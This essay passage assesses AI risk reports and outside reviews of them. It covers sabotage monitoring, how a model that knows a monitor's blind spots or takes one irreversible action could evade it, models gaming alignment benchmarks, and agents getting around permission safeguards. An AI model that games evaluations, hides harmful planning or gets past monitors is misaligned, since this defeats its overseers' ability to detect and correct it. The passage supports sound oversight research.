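METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's pilot report too. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also concluded that risk was low, given the models' limited capabilities.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their effort relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't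 confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that the public version leaves out, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggests.

Jurkovic and colleagues thus accepted the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. The remaining argument, from inability, is a good one, but it will hold only until models become capable enough, which may be soon. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

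Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that outsiders can't yet verify much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the models learned to game them during training. She would like companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

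### Where partial understanding is enough

Many people who build these systems would reply that no other industry waits for complete understanding, and that several imperfect safeguards can add up to a good one. Anthropic's report makes this case, arguing that a model trying to do serious harm would probably need many attempts, that monitors could see many of them, and that catching one would be enough to start fixing the problem. If a monitor detects only 10% of attempts and sabotage takes 30 attempts, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

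The argument doesn't cover an act that takes one attempt and can't be undone. By the same calculation, such an act gets past this monitor 90% of the time, which is a good reason for Anthropic to treat irreversible threats separately. The argument also weakens if the model knows what the monitor overlooks, because thirty attempts may then be no more likely to get it caught than one.

Partial tools are enough, or nearly enough, for the less demanding claims in the first table. An explanation of why the agent deleted a file can be incomplete and still identify the main cause, which an experiment can confirm. A probe for a known warning sign needs a measured error rate but no theory of the model. When auditors look for planted faults, the claim is only about how often they succeed, so current tools can support it even when the success rate is poor, as it was for auditing agents without access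 to the training data. However, that rate is little evidence about faults that nobody planted.

The case for combining methods is strongest for ordinary use. Developers can replay requests, run internal checks, monitor the agent at work, and correct the problems they find. This should be enough for an agent whose mistakes people can notice and undo, and it meets most of the conditions under which doctors and breeders have managed without knowing the mechanism. It isn't enough if one failure in a billion would be a disaster, or if the agent is good at hiding. As Nanda argues about deception, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence when nobody knows how much it misses.

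Sampling and partial reading, even combined, cannot establish that harmful planning is absent on *every* input. The company with the coding agent may not need to show this. It could deny the agent access to its backups, require a second system to approve each release, and argue that sabotage would fail even if the agent planned it. That argument depends on permissions and servers, which engineers understand far better than neural networks, and it holds as long as the agent can't find a way around these safeguards.

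A more capable successor is the hardest case for the combined approach, because nearly all the evidence is about the old model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that he considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. Developers can repeat the tests and audits on each new model, but the successor may also be better at recognising them. To extend an assurance to the successor without starting again, developers would need to know which parts of training produce which traits. Hubinger's 2022 list includes that goal. His main example of progress was the discovery that induction heads form during one short, abrupt phase of training, but researchers know of nothing comparable for honesty.
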